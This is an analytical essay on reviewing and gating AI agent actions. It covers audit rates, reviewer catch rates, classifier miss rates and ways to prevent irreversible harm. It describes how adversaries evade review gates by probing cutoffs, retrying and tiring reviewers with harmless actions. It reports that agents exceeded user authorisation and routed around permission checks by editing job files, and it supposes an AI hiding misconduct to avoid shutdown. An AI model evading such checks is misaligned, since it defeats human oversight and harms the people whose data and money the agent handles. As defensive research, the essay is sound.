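| 9 × gain | 20% | 11% |
| Equal to gain | 100% | 56% |
| Nothing | impossible | impossible |

A short calculation confirms the 20% figure. Reviewers who look at a fifth of all actions and recognise half of the harmful ones they see catch one attempt in ten. An adversary who keeps trying therefore succeeds nine times on average before the first failure, and loses exactly as much from that failure as the nine successes brought in.

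For an agent that performs 10,000 actions a day, a 20% review rate means 2,000 reviews, or about 67 hours of work at two minutes each. The required rate also depends on d, and one half is only an illustrative value. If reviewers caught a quarter of the harmful actions they reviewed, the rate would have to be 40%. AISI reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, so a company should not assume d will stay constant.

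The company can save work by reviewing large claims more often than small ones. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study benefit claims and similar cases in which an audit always exposes a false claim. They use audit rates of the form

rate = (claim − u) / penalty

where u is the profit that a false claim can still make on average, and the penalty includes returning the money. Suppose the penalty is the claim plus $100. To remove all profit, the company must review 50% of $100 claims, 83% of $500 claims and 91% of $1,000 claims. If it tolerates an average profit of $50, these rates fall to 25%, 75% and 86%, and claims of $50 or less need no review. There is no longer a size just below which a claim is suddenly safe. But the method requires a penalty at least as large as the claim.

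*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends an audit whenever a threshold is crossed and random audits otherwise, so that agents cannot behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

### Keeping the review rate up

A review rate deters violations only if the company sticks to it. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes the standard game, in which inspectors are free to choose whether to inspect. The share of people who break the rules settles at the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for a catch. If a review costs $1 and a catch is worth $50, that share is 2%, however severe the penalty. A harsher penalty makes violations rarer at first, but reviews then cost more than they earn, so reviewers cut back and violations rise again.

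In Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations of finite populations, high penalties suppressed crime, but so did penalties barely larger than the gain from the crime, and the risk was greatest in between. The simulations assume that people copy more successful peers, so they are weak guidance for setting a penalty. The basic paradox is a good reason to fix the review rate in advance, and not to cut it because reviewers have found nothing for a month.

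Reviewing more actions than necessary also does harm. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models audits that sometimes flag honest people by mistake. Once the audit rate is high enough to deter cheating, further audits only add false accusations. If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of the honest actions they see, raising the review rate from 20% to 40% increases wrongful rejections from about 40 to 80 a day.

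### Adversaries with nothing to lose

All of this assumes that attackers lose something when they are caught. If P is zero, the required review rate is 1/d, which is above 100% unless reviewers catch everything. A thief who uses a stolen identity loses little when the company closes the account. Someone who plants instructions in a webpage loses even less, because the company suspends its own agent and the attacker can write another page.

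A company can sometimes give potential thieves something to lose. It can set low limits on new accounts and raise them as the accounts build a good record, so that a thief whose old account is closed loses the higher limits. It can also ask business partners for a deposit. But honest newcomers then have to wait or tie up money, and patient thieves can build a good record before they steal.

A company also cannot simply raise the penalty. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti cap it in their model because the law limits penalties and people cannot pay more than they have. They also find that a firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few audits, while a planner who counts that harm chooses milder penalties and more audits.

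For an AI system, it is unclear what P would be. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the economics of deterrence to two language models, one that solves problems and one that audits the answers. The penalty is a training update that makes the penalised behaviour less likely, and Agarwal and colleagues note that the model need not reason about rewards. Their method cut hallucinations on programming benchmarks by as much as 52%, so penalties during training can change behaviour. But if the company does not retrain a deployed model, catching it once does not make its next attempt less likely.

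An AI system that pursued a goal over a long time might have strong reason to avoid detection, because a shutdown would end its chances of reaching the goal. But it might just as well expect a newer model to replace it next month whatever it does, and so have little reason to wait. I would not rely on a review rate that assumes a value of P for such a system.

Random review still stops some attacks by an adversary it cannot deter. At a review rate of 20%, with reviewers who catch half of the attacks they see, it stops 10% of attacks. That may be enough to reveal a long series of false refunds, but nine in ten single disastrous deletions would get through. To prevent those, a company needs to limit what the agent can do or review every deletion.

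### What the defences cost honest users

Secrecy keeps honest users from preparing. A customer who does not know that large refunds require a receipt will leave it out and wait longer. Secrecy can also make the rule less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error from hiding a rule designed to resist gaming, and gives a condition under which it is positive. This could happen in the school example. If the secret cutoff is 150, a family with 120 books that guesses the cutoff is 100 buys no more, and the school wrongly rejects it.

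A company can also reveal part of the rule, such as a set of possible cutoffs that includes the real one. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that choosing the best set can be computationally intractable when people may start with any beliefs. If the company reviews actions at random, it should announce the audit rate but keep secret which actions it will pick. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti point out that people respond to the rate they believe in, so hiding the true rate weakens deterrence if they guess too low.

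Random thresholds remove the safe zone just below a fixed limit. Suppose the gate draws a new limit between $250 and $750 for each refund, with every value equally likely. A request for $499 passes only about half the time. The most profitable request is $375, which passes 75% of the time and yields $281 on average, compared with $500 under a fixed limit of $500. However, some honest refunds between $250 and $500 go to review, and two customers with identical claims may get different treatment. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes this as a trade-off between the efficiency lost to randomness and the efficiency gained by reducing gaming. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) identifies conditions under which the best random rule beats the best fixed one, but notes that existing regulations may restrict random rules in some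 areas.

Retries remove much of the benefit of a random limit. A request for $700 has a 10% chance of passing, but an adversary who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance that at least one attempt passes. The company could draw one random limit per customer each day, which would make identical retries useless but let the customer search for the limit again.

Cumulative totals make it harder to search for the cutoff or to split actions to stay under it, and they treat users with identical histories the same. They mainly burden busy honest users. A shop that returns many small items every week will reach a limit that an occasional customer never would. A higher limit for established shops helps, but it also makes their accounts more attractive to steal.

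Limits on repeated attempts slow down a search. Three answers can narrow a range of $1,024 only to $128. But a fixed limit on refusals is unfair to heavy users. If the gate wrongly refuses 5% of honest requests and locks an account after three refusals in a day, an honest user has about a 1% chance of being locked out when making ten requests that day and an 88% chance when making a hundred. Counting refusals as a share of requests would be fairer, though an adversary could then hide refusals among many harmless requests.

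An adversary can also search for the cutoff with only one refusal, by asking for $50, then $100, and so on until a request fails. If the limit is $500, the ten requests that pass add up to $2,750. An attempt limit would not prevent this, but a cumulative limit of $500 would block the fifth request.

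## When review is worth its cost and when it cannot help

Most defences against adversaries add reviews, and every review takes someone's time and delays the action. A company can decide whether a review is worth that cost without using a quantile. It should review an action when

chance of harm × size of harm × chance that review catches it > cost of the review

Suppose a review costs $5, including the cost of the delay, and catches 14% of harmful actions. A bulk deletion has a 0.5% chance of losing $1,000,000, so reviewing it saves 0.005 × $1,000,000 × 0.14 = $700 on average. A refund has a 2% chance of losing $100, so reviewing it saves $0.28 on average. The company should review the deletions and let the refunds run, but a 99% quantile rule with a $50 limit would review the refunds and let the deletions run.

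The product of the first two terms is the average loss, so this rule is a limit on average loss. With these numbers the limit is $5/0.14, or about $36. The change to database access loses $500 on average, well above that limit. A refund would not be worth a $5 review even if reviewers caught everything, because it loses only $2 on average.

Reviewers also refuse some harmless actions, and the company should include those mistakes in the cost of review. If reviewers wrongly refuse 2% of harmless deletions and each refusal wastes $200 of work, a review costs about $9 instead of $5. The higher cost doesn't change the decision about the deletions, but it raises the limit on average loss to about $64.

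### Unknown chances and unlimited losses

The rule requires the probability of harm, and nobody has a good estimate of that for rare harms, but a rough estimate is often enough. If a bad deletion loses $1,000,000, a $5 review is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 28,000. By the rule of three, the company would need about 84,000 harm-free deletions to be 95% confident that the chance is lower than that. At 50 deletions a day, this would take more than four and a half years, so the company should keep reviewing deletions in the meantime.

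Not knowing how large a loss can be is a bigger problem. Suppose an action's losses follow a power law with a tail index of 0.7 and a 99th percentile of $100. If no loss can exceed $100,000, the average loss is about $26 and a review saves $3.70, less than it costs. If losses can reach $1 million, the average is about $53 and a review saves $7.40. The decision therefore depends on a ceiling that the company may only be guessing at. With no ceiling, the average is infinite and the rule would justify a review at any price.

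Like a limit on expected shortfall, the rule gives a loss that would destroy the company no extra weight beyond its size in dollars. It would let an action with a five-in-a-billion chance of losing $1 billion run unchecked, because a review would save only $0.70 on average.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

The 14% catch rate comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve commands one at a time. In auto mode, a classifier blocks commands that look dangerous and lets the others run.

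A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not really have run. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

People who checked commands after the classifier caught only six of the 116 that auto mode had allowed. If the same rates held for a company's own actions, this human review would save about $28 per deletion, which is still more than the $5 it costs, but less than $3 per access change.

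Anthropic was testing its own product, which it was about to make the default for most of its subscribers. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has since become the built-in starting mode on every plan. The experiment also favoured the classifier, because every command was clearly dangerous and of the kind it is meant to block. The testers had none of their own code at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Even so, carelessness alone does not convincingly explain a gap as large as 75 percentage points.

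Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those prompts are probably for safe commands. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen different modes for different work. In an outside test of planted instructions, none of 720 attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks switched off, so most of the protection came from the models rather than the checks.

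Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. Such review is a reasonable extra check, but the experiment gives little reason to rely on it alone.

### An independent test with an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests with unclear limits. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about cancelling computing jobs, restarting services, and deleting stored files and old code branches. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job" when the list also contains similar jobs belonging to other people. Fixed rules determined which jobs the agent was allowed to touch.

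The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode let 115 of them through, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions. The agent safely completed 32.8% of tasks with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

The most important difference from Anthropic's experiment is that a tester or classifier could recognise the dangerous commands there from the text alone. A command to cancel job 4819, by contrast, looks the same whether the job belongs to the user or to a colleague. In the version Ji and colleagues tested, the classifier received the user's messages and the proposed command, but not the results of earlier tool calls, such as the list of who owned each job. Anthropic had also hidden the agent's reasoning from the classifier, so that the agent could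 not persuade it to approve something.

The second difference is coverage. Auto mode did not check edits to files inside the project folder, on the grounds that users can review and reverse them later. When the usual command for cancelling a job was missing, the agent often edited the file listing the jobs instead. These unchecked edits made up 93 of the 253 actions and 51 of the 115 misses. But the classifier also missed 64 (70%) of the 91 unauthorised actions it did examine, so checking every edit would not have been enough.

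The test dates from April 2026, four months before Anthropic published its results. The miss rate may have fallen since the test, because Anthropic has given the classifier more information about a command's context. Ji and colleagues used artificial environments and had another Claude model judge each action, although a person agreed with its verdict in 44 of 50 cases. They warn against comparing their figure directly with Anthropic's rates from ordinary use. Their test also doesn't show that people would do better, because it included no human reviewers.

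A company should therefore measure the catch rate separately for each type of action. If review catches 19% of bad deletions, it saves an average of $950 per deletion, far more than its $5 cost. But the remaining average loss is $4,050 per deletion, compared with $550 if review catches 89%. A company that assumed the higher rate might wrongly decide that it didn't need backups.

### When more alerts make review worse

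In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate did not change with session length.

Reviewing one action can therefore make the next review less effective. Suppose a company has people review only its 50 daily deletions, and they catch 17% of the bad ones. This saves $42,500 a day on average. If the company adds its 9,950 daily refunds, reviewers will see most deletions after dozens of routine prompts. If their catch rate falls to 5%, they save only $12,500 on deletions and $995 on refunds. The company would pay for 9,950 more reviews and lose about $29,000 more each day. Professional reviewers may not match the testers' rates exactly, but even a much smaller decline would lose more on deletions than reviewing refunds could save.

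*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this problem with 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately difficult to judge. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a fixed number of reviews, called the capacity. Each review beyond that lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when everything goes to review |
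|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker can exploit the reviewer's fatigue by submitting harmless actions first. When a gate sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, an attack placed after 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time. When a gate sent only 26% of them, the attack did not succeed until about 100 harmless actions came before it.

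Turan states that these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve and are not measurements of people. Results from Anthropic's testers support the assumption that performance declines, but the testers started at 17% rather than 100%. The simulation is therefore a good argument for keeping routine actions out of the queue, but it doesn't reliably show how many reviews a person can do.

Reviewers may also disagree about what is dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions as three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Real reviewers might agree more or less, but either way a company should decide what counts as harmful before it measures how much harm its reviewers catch.

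People may give larger decisions more attention. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger. Still, asking people to approve one plan for a data migration is probably better than asking them to approve each of its 200 commands.

A company can test its reviewers with Anthropic's method, by occasionally showing them a dangerous command that will not run. These tests also take some of the reviewers' attention, so there should be few of them.

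### Choosing which actions to review first

If a company can afford only a fixed number of reviews, it should start with those that save the most per dollar. *Risk Is Not Review Value* proposes a score of this kind for checking the answers of language models:

review value = chance that the answer is wrong × how easily a reviewer can correct it × impact / cost

The paper's test used 720 answers, half of which contained planted errors. When reviewers could check 144 answers, ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value caught almost the same number of errors. But the reviewers could correct about 102 of the errors found by review value, compared with 43 of those found by risk alone.

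But ranking by review value put wrong numbers, which are easy to correct, at the front of the queue, and answers that overstated the scope of the evidence never reached a reviewer. The remaining errors, weighted by severity, did more harm than those left by ranking by risk. The weights for severity and ease of correction were assumptions, not measurements of reviewers.

A reviewer at a gate only has to refuse a bad action, not repair it, so the middle term becomes the chance that the reviewer recognises the harm. That chance is probably higher for a deletion than for a change to access rights, because a dry run can list the accounts a deletion would affect. If the two actions have the same average loss, the deletion should go to the reviewer first, and the company should control access changes some other way.

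### Harm that nobody can undo

Fifty deletions a day, each with a 0.5% chance of disaster, cause about 91 disasters a year. Reviewing all of them at $5 each costs about $91,000 a year. If the reviews stop 89% of the disasters, they save about $81 million, far more than they cost. About ten disasters a year still happen, and the company loses about $10 million to them.

Nagaraj and Lee, two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, make a stronger claim, that against irreversible harm no amount of detection can replace prevention. By prevention they mean making the action impossible, for example by never giving the agent the necessary permission. They divide an agent's losses into a recoverable part, which review and rollback can shrink towards zero, and a catastrophic part, which only prevention can shrink. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and costs at least θ. Then, however much the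 company spends on review and rollback,

expected shortfall at level α ≥ θ × the smaller of 1 and p/(1 − α)

This is because the total loss is never below the catastrophic part, and review doesn't change that part. For the deletion, θ is $1,000,000 and p is 0.5%, so the 99% expected shortfall stays at $500,000 or more. If the company's limit is $500, it can tell from θ and p alone that review and rollback won't meet the limit.

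The proof assumes that review cannot stop the irreversible action. This is true of an audit the next morning or an alarm that sounds after the data are gone, but not of a gate, which holds the action until someone has decided whether to allow it. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review blocks a catastrophe with probability q, the bound is multiplied by 1 − q.

| Share of disasters that review stops | 99% expected shortfall of a deletion |
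|---|---|
| None | $500,000 |
| 14% | $430,000 |
| 89% | $55,000 |
| 99.9% | $500 |

A good enough gate could therefore replace prevention, but neither the people nor the classifier in Anthropic's experiment came close to a 99.9% catch rate, even with clearly dangerous commands. The practical case for prevention is strong because of these measured catch rates, not because of the theorem.

Nagaraj and Lee's simulation fits this weaker claim better than their theorem does. The simulated reviewer blocks a harmful action 90% of the time. More review makes catastrophes rarer, but it can't reduce them below about 6.6 per 10,000 customer sessions, or 660 a year for a company with a million sessions a year. The parameters are illustrative, so this rate doesn't describe a real system, but it shows how a small failure rate adds up over many sessions.

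They are also inconsistent about what counts as prevention. In a hospital triage example, they count mandatory human sign-off as prevention because the agent cannot complete the decision alone. But sign-off prevents very little if the person signing approves 86% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did.

Monitoring works much better when harm builds up slowly. In one example, a trading agent drifts towards its limit and would reach it in 20 seconds. A monitor that checks every tenth of a second needs about 3.5 seconds to detect the problem with confidence, which leaves time to stop the agent. A monitor that checks every 30 seconds may not run a single check before the agent reaches the limit. Similarly, someone can stop a series of false refunds partway through, but can't interrupt a single command that deletes every account.

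### The same model in every agent

Nagaraj and Lee's proof that more agents cannot dilute the risk of a shared model also gives the size of the loss floor that remains. Suppose a fault in the model costs every agent an amount M with probability p, and each agent also has independent errors that lose μ on average. As the fleet grows, the independent errors average out, but the shared fault does not. If p is at most 1 − α, the expected shortfall of the average loss per agent approaches

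M × p / (1 − α) + μ

Suppose a bad model update happens on 0.5% of days and costs each agent $1,000, while unrelated errors cost each agent $20 a day on average. As the number of agents grows, the 99% expected shortfall approaches $520 per agent, although the average loss is $25. Without the shared fault, it would approach $20. Going from a hundred agents to a thousand barely changes the $520 per agent but multiplies the company's total loss on a bad day by ten.

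This result depends on the fault affecting a fixed share of the fleet. If only a tenth of the agents use the faulty model, the floor falls to $70. Releasing an update to a few agents first has a similar effect, as long as the fault appears before the company updates the rest. The theorem does not establish how often real agents fail together. Mohammadi's finding that agents usually reacted to the same planted instruction in the same way supports the assumption for attacks, but it is weaker evidence about the size of the losses.

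Using different models might not remove the floor if the agents influence each other. Nagaraj and Lee conjecture that agents with no shared model can still have large losses together if they copy each other more under stress. In an experiment they cite, language models followed the crowd less often than financial professionals did, but no experiment has tested whether stress changes this. A company should take the shared-model result seriously now and treat the conjecture about copying as a reason to run tests.

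### Rules that need no tail estimate

The rule for reviews compares a review only with letting the action run unchecked. The company can also forbid the action, which is sometimes better than either. Suppose a bulk deletion is worth $1,000 to the company when nothing goes wrong, and ignore false alarms:

| Choice | Average result per deletion |
|---|---|
| Let it run unchecked | about −$4,000 |
| $5 review that catches 14% of disasters | about −$3,300 |
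| Automatic check that catches 89%, at negligible cost | about +$450 |
| Ban | $0 |

The human review is worth its $5, but the company would do better to ban the deletion than to rely on review. This comparison still uses an estimated loss. If the company has no credible estimate, it can ban that type of action based on the worst harm the action could cause.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) is a framework for deciding whether to authorise an AI system. It includes some prohibitions that no business benefit can outweigh. It classifies a system by how bad the harm would be without safeguards, so a good safeguard does not lower the classification. It also requires every limit on the agent's actions to work regardless of what the model writes. For example, the payment server itself should reject a refund above the limit.

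Claude Code's "hard denies" are actions its classifier is supposed never to approve, such as sending secrets outside the company, but the classifier first has to recognise them. Removing the agent's access is a more reliable ban, if the company removes every route to the same result. In AmPermBench, the agents that could not find the command to cancel a job changed the job file instead.

A company that bans an action loses all the useful work the ban prevents, and sometimes more. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tested coding agents under strict security policies, found that blocked agents tended to continue until they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution, rather than stop early. Someone also has to do the forbidden task by hand, and may make mistakes.

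Exposure caps limit the size of a loss without anyone having to estimate its probability. Suppose one call can delete at most 100 accounts and lose at most $10,000. Deleting 10,000 accounts then takes 100 calls. If the list of accounts is wrong and someone notices after the first call, the company loses $10,000 instead of $1,000,000. If nobody checks, the agent works through the whole list and the company loses the full $1,000,000. The cap therefore needs a pause between batches or a limit on the running total. Either one slows down every large job, including the great majority that have nothing wrong with them.

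Safe defaults make the less harmful version of an action the normal one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) recorded that Claude Code was read-only until the user approved a change, and could write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders. Nagaraj and Lee suggest that customer-service agents write drafts that a person must send. But if an agent drafts 10,000 refunds a day, the people who have to approve them all get tired and approve almost anything.

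A delay is often a better default than review for deletions. The agent could hide the accounts at once, and the system could erase them after 30 days unless someone objects. This makes a mistake reversible without anyone having to spot it beforehand. The company has to pay for storage and cannot immediately erase data for customers who ask. A delay also doesn't help with leaked data, which nobody can recall.

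For actions that must remain possible, a company can use stress scenarios, like those on Taleb's crisis list, and compare the loss in each one with the largest loss the company could survive. Srivastava's framework separates the loss under stress from the average loss and the tail loss, and includes a proposed requirement for each system's stressed loss.

Nagaraj and Lee recommend reverse stress testing, which starts from the loss instead. If the company could not survive losing $50 million, it looks for sequences of permitted actions that could lose that much, then removes a permission or adds a cap to block each sequence.

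A company cannot use scenarios to rank thousands of daily actions, and scenarios can lead it to spend heavily on very unlikely events. Almost any agent with broad permissions could ruin a company through some conceivable sequence of actions, so someone still has to judge which sequences are plausible enough to act on. Srivastava does not claim that the framework improves decisions, and lists seven hypotheses for others to test.
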